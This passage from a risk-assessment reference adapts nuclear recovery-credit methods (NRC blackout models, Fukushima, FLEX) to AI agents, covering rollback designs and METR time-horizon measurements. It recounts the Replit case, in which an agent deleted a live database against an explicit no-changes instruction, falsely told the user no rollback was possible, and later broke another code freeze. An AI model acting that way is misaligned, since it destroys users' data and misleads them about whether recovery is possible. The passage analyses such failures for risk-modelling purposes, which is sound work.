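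A fixed floor can also overstate the risk at a plant whose recovery actions are independent. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, recommends a floor of $10^{-5}$ for low dependence, $10^{-6}$ for very low dependence and no floor for actions that meet its criteria for independence. The NRC also accepts values below $10^{-5}$ with a good justification, but its analysts must consult a human reliability expert before using such values to rate the significance of a plant's safety lapse.

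Recovery actions can also compete for the same time and people. A crew may try one recovery several times before turning to another, which leaves less time for the second. The NRC therefore wants more pessimistic assumptions for the later attempts. If two diesel generators fail, it limits credit to the recovery of one, because staff would most likely work on the one that is easier to fix. It is also wary of crediting recovery in two systems at once, unless there is ample time and staff or one of the fixes is simple.

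### What Fukushima did to recovery

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its emergency generators. The disaster that caused the blackout also removed much of what people needed to restore power. In *Algorithms for Incorporation of Dynamic Recovery*, Rodi (2012) observes that the lack of road access and infrastructure made matters worse and prevented protective actions.

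A model that treats recovery routes as independent can badly underestimate this kind of accident. Suppose a plant has three ways to restore cooling in time, and each fails in one blackout out of ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail in one blackout out of 1,000. Now suppose that one blackout in twenty comes from a disaster that blocks all three routes. The probability that nothing works is

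$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 0.051,$$

or about fifty times higher. Adding a fourth route of the same kind would lower it only to 0.0501. The plant would gain far more from a route that could survive the disaster, such as equipment stored on high ground that staff could reach without using the roads.

Fukushima also exposed a recovery credit hidden in the mission time. Rodi explains that analysts generally assume workers can replace a failed component within 24 hours, so they end the modeled accident there. In effect, this gives full credit for recovery at hour 24 without requiring analysts to justify it. Rodi argues that 24 hours was inadequate for Fukushima and that the industry needs to address the assumption. American outage data support the concern, since about a quarter of outages on the weather curve last more than a day.

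Several reactors at one site may need the same people and equipment. NRC tells its analysts that recovery is less likely when several reactors lose offsite power than when one does, and that they should not give two reactors full credit for a generator that can serve either. But it has them assess each reactor separately, without adding the results together. The American Nuclear Society's 2024 standard for analyzing radioactive releases covers accidents at a single reactor. It includes the status of systems shared with other reactors but leaves out multi-reactor releases and interactions like those at Fukushima.

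### The dispute over portable equipment

The accident led regulators and plant owners in many countries to reassess their means of emergency response (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency [NEA], 2014). American plants adopted a program called FLEX (diverse and flexible coping strategies), which provides portable pumps and generators for a long loss of AC power. Whether this equipment should lower a plant's calculated risk, and by how much, has been contentious ever since.

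The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wrote two white papers on how to credit portable equipment and later combined them with advice on including that equipment in a PRA. NRC staff responded with comments in 2017 and an updated assessment in 2022, but the agency has not endorsed the industry's guidance. NRC's *RASP Handbook, Volume 1, Update To Section 6* (2017) revised the agency's own handbook to address crediting portable equipment.

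By December 2025, NRC's plant models included FLEX, using reliability data from an owners' group, but the credit was off by default and analysts had to switch it on when they assessed an event. NRC expected to turn it on in the standard models later, perhaps as early as 2026. Even then, the models would credit FLEX only in blackouts where the reactor was not leaking coolant and its initial cooling had worked. In other blackouts, NRC expects core damage to occur before workers can move, connect and start the equipment.

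Recovery with the portable equipment must meet the same criteria as any other recovery. NRC asks whether operators would recognize the need for the equipment, whether enough people could deploy it under accident conditions, and how often the plant maintains and tests it. Several pumps may also share a weakness. If they all draw water through one hose and the plant has no spare, a break in that hose disables them all.

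Using FLEX can make other recoveries less likely. At minimum staffing, most plants would reassign the people trying to fix the diesel generators to the portable equipment. To save the batteries, many plants also disconnect electrical loads, including some that the diesel generators need to start or run. NRC's models credit diesel repair even after this point, but under the handbook, analysts should remove the credit unless the plant has enough staff and has the training and procedures to reconnect the loads.

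Crediting the return of grid power has a similar problem. Most of the models do so even after the safety batteries have run out. But operators typically need battery power to work the breakers that connect the grid to the safety buses, so power could reach the site boundary but not the pumps. Analysts should drop this credit too, unless operators have another way to work the breakers, with a procedure and training for it.

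The models may give too little credit in other respects. They ignore the spare set of FLEX equipment, although some plants might have time to install it if the first set failed. They also give no FLEX credit for leaks and early cooling failures at plants with permanently installed FLEX equipment, although that equipment might work fast enough to prevent core damage. The NRC tells analysts to check the arrangements at the plant they are assessing.

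### Too little credit and too much

Leaving out recovery can direct safety spending to the wrong problem, even though it may seem cautious. In the hypothetical reactor described earlier, blackouts cause core damage 10 times per 100,000 years without recovery credit and 1.35 times with it. Suppose pipe breaks that nobody could fix in time cause another 3. Without recovery credit, blackouts look more than three times as dangerous as pipe breaks, and the owner might spend the safety budget on batteries. With credit, pipe breaks are the larger risk. Rodi, whose own calculation for one plant gave a much lower estimate of its blackout risk, argues that existing industry methods often overestimate that risk substantially. The plant's operator supported his work and stood to gain from a lower figure, though that doesn't make his general point wrong.

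Generous credit for recovery can hide a weak design. Suppose a second plant had worse generators than the hypothetical reactor and suffered twice as many blackouts. An analyst who halved its probability of nonrecovery, from 0.135 to 0.0675, would get the same result, 1.35. The two plants would look equally safe, although the second would depend much more on its crew. If that crew were no better than the first plant's, the true risk would be twice the calculated one.

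Plants can earn recovery credit by changing what their crews can do. The station blackout rule of 1988 required plants to improve their procedures and training for restoring AC power, and some plants added emergency power sources. By 2005, NRC put the average frequency of core damage from blackouts at about 3 per million years of reactor operation, down from an earlier high of about 20. It attributed the decline to plant modifications, better component performance and improved risk modelling, among other factors. Some of the decline therefore came from changes in the calculation, and the totals alone don't show how much.

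Recovery credit can also distort the measured effect of a fault if the analyst applies it in only one of the two calculations being compared, with and without the fault. Suppose a fault raises a plant's core damage frequency from 2 to 10 per million years in a model with no portable pump, and a pump would prevent three quarters of these accidents with or without the fault. With the pump in both calculations, the frequency rises from 0.5 to 2.5 per million years, an increase of 2. If the analyst credits the pump only in the calculation with the fault, the frequency appears to rise from 2 to 2.5, an increase of 0.5. The NRC therefore requires analysts to credit such equipment in both calculations, unless it could help only when the fault is present.

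## What do failure, recovery and the time limit mean for an AI agent?

A reactor blackout starts at a known moment and sets off alarms, but an AI agent's mistake can look like ordinary work, because a database executes a wrong command the same way as a right one. A risk model of an agent therefore needs a separate state for undetected failures.

Suppose a company lets an agent change the live database that holds its customers' orders and send files to outside partners. The agent's job is to merge duplicate customer records and send one partner a weekly summary. One afternoon it mistakes the orders table for a temporary copy and deletes it. It also attaches the full customer list to the partner's message instead of the summary.

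The six-state model below is original to this reference and extends the three-state blackout model to this agent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites another Markov model of agents, by Tran-Truong and Le.

| State | The orders table in this state |
|---|---|
| Normal work | The table is intact and the agent is merging records |
| Unnoticed deviation | The table is gone, and neither the agent nor anyone else knows |
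| Noticed deviation | Someone knows, but the agent can still change the database |
| Contained | The agent's login no longer works, but the table is still missing |
| Restored | The table is back before its loss did lasting harm |
| Irreversible harm | No usable copy of the table remains |

The agent's mistake moves the system from normal work to an unnoticed deviation. Returning to normal work takes three steps: noticing the deviation, containing it and restoring the table. Until the table is restored, the system can also move to irreversible harm, a state it cannot leave.

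Rollback can restore the missing table, but it doesn't detect the loss or stop the agent. Self-correction can do all three if the agent sees that the table is gone, stops deleting things and has permission to restore a backup. People can also do all three, for example when an engineer sees an alert, disables the agent's login and starts a rollback.

The engineer and the backup are then two steps in one route. Suppose the engineer notices in time in 70 percent of cases and the backup works in 90 percent. If these chances are independent, recovery succeeds in 63 percent of cases. An analyst who counted the engineer and the backup as alternative routes would get 97 percent.

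### Each harm has its own window

Suppose the company makes a backup every night and keeps it for seven days. If the agent deletes the table on Tuesday afternoon, the last good backup is from Monday night and expires the following Monday night, so the window for restoring the table is a little over six days. Tuesday morning's orders are not in that backup, so unless another record of them exists, the window for recovering them closes as soon as the agent deletes the table. If the warehouse plans its deliveries from the table at 6 p.m., the window for preventing late deliveries is only a few hours.

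A less obvious mistake could go unnoticed until it was too late to restore the data from a backup. If the agent had changed some prices instead of deleting the table, the nightly backups would have copied the wrong prices, and after a week no backup would have the right ones. A missing table probably stops the website within minutes, but people might not notice wrong prices for a month.

For the customer list, the window closes when the message leaves. The partner may agree to delete the file, which could limit how far the data spreads, but the company can't make the partner's staff forget what they read. In the formula for the frequency of harm, $w$ is zero, so the credit $f \times G(w)$ is also zero, however good the company's backups are. A mail system that holds outgoing files for ten minutes would create a ten-minute window. If someone notices and stops such messages at a constant rate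 of 2 per hour, the delay would prevent about 28 percent of the disclosures.

### The race between recovery and harm

Backups expire at a known time, but a running agent could take its next harmful step at any moment. Suppose the agent has copied the customer list into its working folder and might attach it to any message it sends from then on. Let harm arrive at a constant rate $h$ and recovery at a constant rate $r$, independently of each other. The chance that neither has happened by time $t$ is $e^{-(r+h)t}$, and recovery then arrives in the next short interval $dt$ with probability $r\,dt$. Adding this up over all times gives

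$$P(\text{recovery first}) = \int_0^\infty r\,e^{-(r+h)t}\,dt = \frac{r}{r+h}.$$

This is a standard result for two competing exponential times. With hypothetical rates of $r = 2$ and $h = 0.5$ per hour, recovery takes half an hour on average, harm takes two hours on average, and recovery comes before harm with probability $2/2.5 = 0.80$. A fixed deadline of two hours would raise the probability to 0.98, because an uncertain window adds risk here as it did for the reactor.

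Containment can improve the odds even before anyone restores the system. Suppose that staff need 15 minutes on average to notice and contain the deviation, and another 15 to restore the system. Each stage has a rate of 4 per hour and a probability of $4/4.5$, or 0.89, of finishing before harm occurs, given that none has occurred when the stage starts. If harm can still occur during restoration, both stages must finish before it does, which happens with probability 0.79. But if containment removes the danger, only the first stage matters and the probability stays at 0.89. Disabling the agent's access would remove the danger for the customer list, but it would not stop the backups of the orders table from expiring.

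This assumes that someone would eventually notice every deviation. Suppose instead that 30 percent would go unnoticed until the harm occurred, however long that took. Recovery could then come before the harm only in the other 70 percent, so its probability would fall to $0.7 \times 0.80 = 0.56$.

The nonrecovery curve, which leaves harm aside, becomes

$$1 - G(t) = 0.3 + 0.7\,e^{-2t}.$$

It falls to 0.39 after one hour and 0.31 after two, then levels off at 0.30, so extending the window from two hours to four prevents hardly any more harm. The durations of power outages have a long tail, but the power eventually comes back. For deviations that nobody notices, the recovery rate is zero from the start. These cases resemble those in the NRC's method where the crew misunderstands the situation and gains nothing from extra time.

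Faster recovery helps little with this problem. Doubling $r$ to 4 per hour raises the overall probability from 0.56 to 0.62, and even instant recovery would raise it only to 0.70. Halving the 30 percent of deviations that nobody notices would raise it from 0.56 to 0.68. An analyst could easily miss this, because a log of the deviations that staff caught would leave out that 30 percent and show an average recovery time of under half an hour.

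### Steps, hours and human time

The rates so far are per hour, but an agent has a chance to notice its own error at each step, which consists of an action and its result. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measures time in steps. It records the first step at which an agent makes a "claim", which ends the episode, and treats an agent that never makes one as censored at step 20.

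To compare a step-based rate with a backup schedule or a person's response time, an analyst has to know how long the steps take. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of noticing its error at each step, noticing takes 20 steps on average. That is a little over three minutes at ten seconds a step, but two hours if every step includes a six-minute test.

Speeding up the agent affects self-correction and human intervention differently. Suppose the agent in the race runs ten times as fast, so that $h$ rises from 0.5 to 5 per hour. If the agent catches its own errors, $r$ also rises tenfold, and the probability that recovery comes first stays at 0.80. But if recovery depends on a person who still needs half an hour, the probability drops to $2/7$, or 0.29. Pausing the agent stops its steps, but the backups still expire.

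The best-known measurements of agents use a third clock. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a person needs to do it. An agent that does ten hours of human work in one hour also has ten hours' worth of chances to fail, so an analyst would have to multiply a failure rate per human hour by ten to get the rate per wall-clock hour.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are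 tenfold increases in human time.

### Errors the agent has already corrected

A measured success rate already includes the agent's self-correction. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, makes a serious error in 40 of them and corrects 24 of those errors before it finishes. The benchmark records 84 successes and 16 failures. An analyst who knows that the agent corrects 60 percent of its errors might multiply the 16 percent failure rate by 0.4 and get 6.4 percent, but this counts the same corrections twice.

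The analyst can start from the 40 errors and credit self-correction, or start from the 16 failures and not credit it. Human intervention could still reduce the 16 failures if nobody was supervising the agent during the test. Rollback is harder to classify, because if the agent used saved versions of its files to undo errors during the test, the success rate already includes some rollback as well as self-correction.

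The right starting point also depends on whether the agent can undo the harm. If it deletes a table and restores it a minute later, the benchmark can fairly count the run as a success, so the 16 failures are a reasonable starting point for harms of this kind. Sending out the customer list can't be undone, but the benchmark may still count the run as a success if the agent then finishes merging the records. For disclosures, the analyst needs to know how many of the 40 errors sent data out, including any among the 24 counted as corrected.

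The reported gains in agents' abilities probably come partly from better self-correction. In its account of METR's original study, Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) lists adapting to errors among the reasons newer models can complete longer tasks. A risk model that lowers the failure rate to reflect those gains, and then adds a separate credit for self-correction, would count part of the improvement twice.

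### Ord's constant hazard

METR's headline measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model is predicted to complete with 50 percent probability. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation, that success declines with task length because an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. The time horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-day task has a 25 percent chance of completing a two-day task.

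The model predicts that the horizon for 80 percent success is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or about 0.32, times the horizon for 50 percent success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR estimated horizons of 15 minutes at 80 percent and 59 minutes at 50 percent, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. He thought the fit suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

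If that were right, there would be little self-correction to credit. But we would also expect a constant failure rate from an agent that recovers often. Suppose one agent makes an error every human hour on average and quickly corrects 80 percent of them, while another makes an error every five human hours and never corrects any. Both fail at a rate of 0.2 per human hour and have a half-life of about three and a half hours. METR's curve would be the same for both, although the first agent would have five times as many chances to send data that nobody can get back.

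Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant hazard for a different reason. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted a new analysis that fitted Weibull curves, $S(t) = \exp\{-(t/s)^{\kappa}\}$, to METR's data. $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $s$ sets the scale. The hazard is constant if the shape $\kappa$ is 1 and falls over time if $\kappa$ is smaller. The estimates of $\kappa$ were around 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for humans. A falling hazard would be consistent with an agent getting better at catching errors as it learns the task.

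It would also fit a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as with the power outages. Ord's original paper raised this possibility in a footnote, and Zhao works it out in detail. Whenever the slope $\beta$ of a curve that METR fits is at most 1, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve. Even if the hazard rises within every task, the mixture can produce that curve when the tasks differ enough in difficulty. A single curve of success against task length therefore can't show that hazards fall as an agent works.

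Repeated runs of the same task can help show how the hazard changes within a task, which the overall success curve alone cannot. Zhao assumes that the hazard within each task follows a Weibull shape $k$, and that separate runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. For an overall curve with $\beta = 0.8$, at the task length where half of single runs succeed, two runs of the same task would both succeed 33 percent of the time if the hazard falls with $k = 0.8$, 36 percent if it is constant, and 43 percent if it rises with $k = 2$. The percentage increases with $k$ because tasks must differ more in difficulty to produce the same overall curve.

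Zhao found no model in METR's data whose 95 percent interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. Comparing runs from different batches indicated a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data release, and for three of the five strong models that Zhao could test this way in the newer release. But when Zhao compared all pairs of runs in the newer release and used only tasks that people had been timed on, the evidence of a rising hazard disappeared for all ten strong models.

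This is weak evidence for a rising hazard. It depends on several assumptions that the data can't verify, and Zhao says AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting, though the author checked the proofs and results. The inference also assumes that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer task. If it doesn't, a high $k$ may only mean that difficulty increases faster with task length for agents than for people. Zhao suggests running the same task at several lengths and inserting errors, which could separate recovery from differences in difficulty.

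The agreement between runs also matters for recovery by retrying. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's observation that a model's runs on a given task all had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. After a failure, a second attempt by the same agent is therefore more likely to fail than its average failure rate suggests.

### Where METR's measurements stand

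By 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the strongest models well. In January, METR (2026) released a larger test suite, on which the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. But METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

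METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models remained weaker at judgment than at coding, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

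Even a time horizon of a week on METR's tasks would be a poor guide to how an agent would perform in a production database. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR lists "unpunishing" among the ways its tasks differ from real work. On a forgiving task, an agent can recover from a mistake that would be irreversible with live customer data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. The companies' work differs from METR's tasks in many ways, so errors that are harder to correct may explain only part of the gap.

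The uncertainty is even greater at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99 percent horizon at one twentieth of the length that METR's log-logistic curve implies, and the data don't show which is right. An analyst therefore can't confidently estimate the chance of a rare failure from either curve, and would also need to estimate how many of those failures someone could reverse.

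### Recovery in existing AI risk models

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to bring nuclear-style methods to AI. Its method traces pathways from an AI system's capabilities and other properties to harms in society, and assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in a broad band. The paper presents three advances: a systematic search for hazards, the modelling of risk pathways, and the management of uncertainty. None of these is a method for estimating recovery, although an assessor could take recovery into account when judging how likely a pathway is to end in harm.

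Broad risk bands, such as the orders of magnitude Wisakanto and colleagues suggest, would hide much of that credit. A recovery probability of 0.80 divides the risk by five, and one of 0.56 divides it by about 2.3. Either reduction could leave the estimate in the same band, so readers could check the recovery assumption only if the assessor recorded it separately.

Wisakanto and colleagues also give reasons why a repairable fault tree would be hard to build for an AI system. Engineers can divide a power network into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but a neural network has no comparable parts. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never listed. A recovery rate measured on familiar errors may likewise not hold for a new one, particularly if the agent's actions also damage the backups or the logs.

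SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, takes a more numerical approach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a scenario into parameters, estimates the risk without AI, and then uses indicators such as benchmark scores to estimate how much AI adds. SaferAI intends the method to cover loss of control as well as misuse, but has mainly applied it to cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine attack scenarios, with baseline estimates from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. Neither paper makes recovery a separate step in the six-step method, though a modeller could include it as a scenario parameter.

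Baselines from past cases probably include some recovery already. If a company restored its files after an attack, its recorded loss is what remained after the restoration. A modeller who reduced that loss again for recovery would count the recovery twice, just as with an agent's success rate. Even using the old losses unchanged could understate future ones, because AI may speed up the attack without speeding up the defenders. If defenders restore systems at a rate of 2 per hour and lasting damage occurs at a rate of 0.5 per hour, the damage comes first 20 percent of the time. If AI makes the attack four times as fast, that rises to 50 percent, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

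## When can rollback be credited as recovery?

Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. For the company whose agent deleted the orders table, it means putting the table back as it stood on Monday night. An analyst can credit this against the permanent loss of the table if the saved copy is good and someone restores it before it expires.

### How a system goes back

A snapshot preserves all of a system's data at one moment. Copying a large database every few minutes would be slow, so some systems use copy-on-write, in which the storage system writes the new version of a record in a new place and keeps the old one whenever the agent changes it. A snapshot is then little more than a list of the versions that were current at the time, and restoring it makes those versions current again. Neon, a company that sells a database of this kind, suggests saving a snapshot whenever an agent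 modifies an app, so that the code and the data can be rolled back together.

Version control does a similar job for files. Git, the best-known tool, can return a directory to any saved version, but it tracks only files inside the directory where someone set it up.

In a transaction, a database runs the agent's commands provisionally, then either commits them all, which makes the changes permanent, or discards them all. If the agent had deleted the orders inside an open transaction, the company could have discarded the deletion without losing anything. Once a transaction commits, the company can no longer discard it and needs a backup to recover the data.

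Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early attempt to give agents an undo function with these tools. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, so an agent could act first if its user could reverse the action. They offered two options for databases. The first keeps the transaction open until the user decides, which guarantees the undo but may make other users wait. The second commits at once and has the language model write a reversing command. GoEX tests that command on a small imitation of the database, but the model writes the imitation too, so the same mistake could make both the command and its test wrong.

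For web services, GoEX records whether each reversing command worked, and Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong the first time. That risk is reasonable for chat messages but not for the only copy of a table. Their paper presents a design and does not measure how often its undo succeeds.

Some tasks take too long for one transaction, because an open transaction can hold up everyone else who needs the same data. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones that commit separately. If the series can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions to amend the part already done. An agent that has booked a flight and a hotel but then finds no rental car would cancel the hotel, then the flight. This doesn't restore the original state exactly. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and it may have turned away another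 guest in the meantime.

### Lost work and lost time

A restore returns the data to an earlier moment, called the recovery point. Anything written after that moment is lost unless another record exists. If the last backup ran at 12 a.m. on Tuesday and the agent deleted the table at 3 p.m. that day, the company loses 15 hours of orders, or 300 orders at 20 an hour.

The recovery point has to come before the mistake, so rollback can discard much more work when people notice the mistake late. Suppose the agent changed some prices at 3 p.m. on Tuesday and nobody noticed until 3 p.m. on Friday. Restoring the whole database to Monday midnight would discard 87 hours of orders, a total of 1,740. Hourly backups would save at most 15 of those hours. The company would do better to copy only the prices from the backup, if it could be sure that the agent had changed nothing else.

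Recovery time includes noticing the fault, deciding what to do and running the restore, and all three must fit within the same time window. Suppose the warehouse needs the deleted table by 6 p.m., three hours after the deletion. Staff take either 30 minutes or two hours to notice, and the restore takes either 45 or 90 minutes, with all four combinations equally likely. Each stage always takes less than three hours, but when both are slow, which happens in one case out of four, they take three and a half hours and miss the deadline. An analyst who compared each stage separately with the deadline would wrongly credit recovery in that case too.

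A restored database may also fail to match the program that uses it. The AI coding platform Replit warns in *Data recovery* that an app's code and its database have to be restored separately. To bring back both, the user has to restore the database, roll the app back to the matching checkpoint and publish it again. Recovery time should therefore be measured until the app works.

### Agent systems built around undo

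*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faulty cloud services without human help and can undo their repairs. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it and a third carries out a repair plan of up to 20 commands. The system records the state of the service before the repair and afterwards calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the score has risen or the service has crashed, an undo agent reverses the recorded actions, starting with the latest. STRATUS refuses commands that it can't undo or replaces them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

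In a test on 13 repair problems, STRATUS, using GPT-4o, solved nine when it could undo a failed repair and try again. It solved three when each new attempt started from the state the last one had left the service in, and two when it had only one attempt. The set is small, but the result fits the idea that a botched repair makes the next one harder.

The result is weaker evidence for recovery credit, because the safety argument for STRATUS assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to achieve for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems. The severity score also limits what STRATUS will undo. For example, STRATUS would keep a repair that corrupted prices without raising an alert. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, which commits an agent's work only if it meets the task's conditions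 and keeps the data meaningful. Someone still has to write checks that detect a wrong price.

Harm can also occur before the undo. In one of the STRATUS paper's illustrations, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. Customers using the service in between might be affected, even though the other agents never see the worse state.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently depending on whether they can be reversed. When an agent books a trip, Atomix lets the reservations go through immediately because it can cancel them later, but it holds the confirmation email until the whole booking is ready to commit. If the booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations and discards the email.

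The first recovery test simulated retail customer service, with a 30 percent chance of a fault in each tool call. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (57 percent). Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work completed 16 (53 percent), not a statistically significant difference. The other methods completed between 0 and 7 percent.

Atomix and checkpoints differed in a second test, which used messages that could not be unsent. In 500 trials where the message should not have gone out, checkpoint replay sent it 200 times and saga-style compensation sent it 400 times. Atomix never sent it, and neither did two older methods that the experimenters had specially connected to the email tool. When the message was mislabeled, so that Atomix didn't hold it back, Atomix sent it 300 times.

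These counts mostly reflect the design of the test rather than failure rates in practice. The test had 100 trials for each of five reasons for cancelling, such as a tool failure or a timeout. Compensation sent the message every time for four of the reasons and never for the fifth, which gives 80 percent. A company whose agents mostly cancelled for the fifth reason would see a figure near zero. Mohammadi and colleagues likewise describe their fault rate as a setting for stress tests, not an estimate of how often faults occur in use.

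*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back local changes as well. The agent works on a separate copy of the files, its outgoing messages wait in an outbox, and Cordon checks the whole chain of actions before releasing anything. Checking the whole chain matters when each step looks harmless alone. An agent might read a log that contains a password, summarize the log and post the summary to a staff channel. Cordon tracks where the summary came from, so it can stop the post even if the summary no longer contains the exact password. Cordon stopped all 45 workflows that the team had designed to break a policy, while methods based on existing defenses stopped 14.

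Cordon's median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds to discard changes that had not yet taken effect. That time does not indicate how long a company would need to rebuild a live database from last night's backup.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit by telling its AI agent what he wanted. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

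The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to a July 19 post by Lemkin that appears in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. He first posted about the deletion on July 18, so he had the data back within about a day of reporting the loss.

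Accounts differ on how the data was recovered. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered it manually, while SFist (2025) reported that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup and called the agent's claim a "hallucination". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, described a one-click restore of the whole project, according to the technology news site The Stack. None of these accounts gives the number of restored records, so they don't establish that the recovery was complete. The Stack also noted that Lemkin never posted his full prompts or the whole sequence of events, and that "production" overstated the status of a project he had put together so quickly. NDTV reported that Masad promised a postmortem.

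The backup was good, but it counted as recovery only because Lemkin ignored the agent. In a blog post on the case, Vanlightly calls this lucky. A user who believed the agent might have started again from nothing while the saved data expired, even though Replit's documentation at the time contradicted the agent. An analyst should therefore assume that people will look up whether a restore is possible only if their procedures tell them to.

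The case also can't simply be used to credit recovery on Replit today. Masad announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, which should make such deletions less likely but also changes how recovery works. Replit now states that an ordinary rollback leaves the database unchanged by default and never restores the live one. The user has to restore the live database separately, and can go back 7 days on one plan and 28 days on two others. A customer who moved to the cheaper 7-day plan would lose three quarters of that window.

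### Five conditions for a successful rollback

Rollback succeeds only if several conditions are met in turn. The table gives an illustrative probability for each condition, assuming the ones above it hold.

| Condition | How it could fail | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A clean saved state exists | The last backup job failed | 0.95 |
| The agent has not altered it | The agent's login can also delete backups | 0.98 |
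| Someone notices before it expires | Wrong prices look normal for a month | 0.80 |
| The restore works in time | The backup is unreadable or takes too long to load | 0.95 |
| The fault does not recur | The agent resumes and deletes the table again | 0.90 |

Multiplying them gives

$$0.95 \times 0.98 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 0.64.$$

Rollback fails in more than a third of cases, even though every condition except noticing the problem holds at least 90 percent of the time. Making the restore perfect would raise the chance of a successful rollback only to 0.67. Raising the chance of noticing from 0.80 to 0.95 would raise it to 0.76, so better monitoring may justify more recovery credit than better backup software.

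The second condition deserves close attention despite its high value. If the agent can reach the backups with the same login it uses for the table, one mistaken command could delete both. Extra copies under the same login would do little to reduce this common-cause risk, but a copy that the agent has no permission to change would protect against it.

The restore probability should be the easiest of the five to measure, because a company can practice restores whenever it likes. The agent experiments don't give its value in ordinary use. STRATUS assumes a perfect undo, and the faults in the Atomix tests were artificial. Cordon passed all 15 checks that work could resume, but even if those checks were independent trials, the failure rate could be as high as 18 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

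In *Lost of database records*, a post on Replit's user forum, a user reported losing every record on a Sunday, with seven days of history available. The restore function returned an error, and support had still not fixed it by Friday, when most of the seven-day window for restoring had passed. One unverified complaint can't give a failure rate, but it shows why the time for a second attempt should be counted against the same window as the first.

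Rollback can also recreate the conditions that led to the mistake. According to documentation The Stack quoted in 2025, a Replit rollback reverted the agent's conversation as well as the data, so the restored agent would see no record of its error. Lemkin's agent broke another code freeze on July 20, the day after he reported the successful rollback. Repeated runs of the same task by the same model tend to end the same way, so 0.90 is probably too high if the agent resumes with the same instructions and permissions.

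The product counts every recurrence as a failure, which is slightly too harsh if the company could restore the table again. In the six-state model, a recurrence would send the system back to the unnoticed deviation. If the second deletion were as recoverable as the first, the chance $P$ of ending with the table restored would satisfy

$$P = 0.708\,(0.90 + 0.10\,P),$$

where 0.708 is the product of the first four conditions. This gives $P \approx 0.69$. The analyst should use it only if the window for the second deletion is as long as the first, and if the company still has a clean copy to restore.

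### Effects that rollback can't reach

Restoring an agent's memory does not undo what the agent did to the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's own context from the changes it has made elsewhere, and sorts actions by whether they change anything, have an exact inverse or have no practical compensation. *POLAR* (2026) recounts a simpler definition from research on automated planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. For recovery credit, someone also has to know that sequence, have permission to carry it out and finish it within the time window. By that test, deleting the orders table becomes irreversible once the last good backup expires.

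| What the agent did | What rollback or compensation restores | What remains |
|---|---|---|
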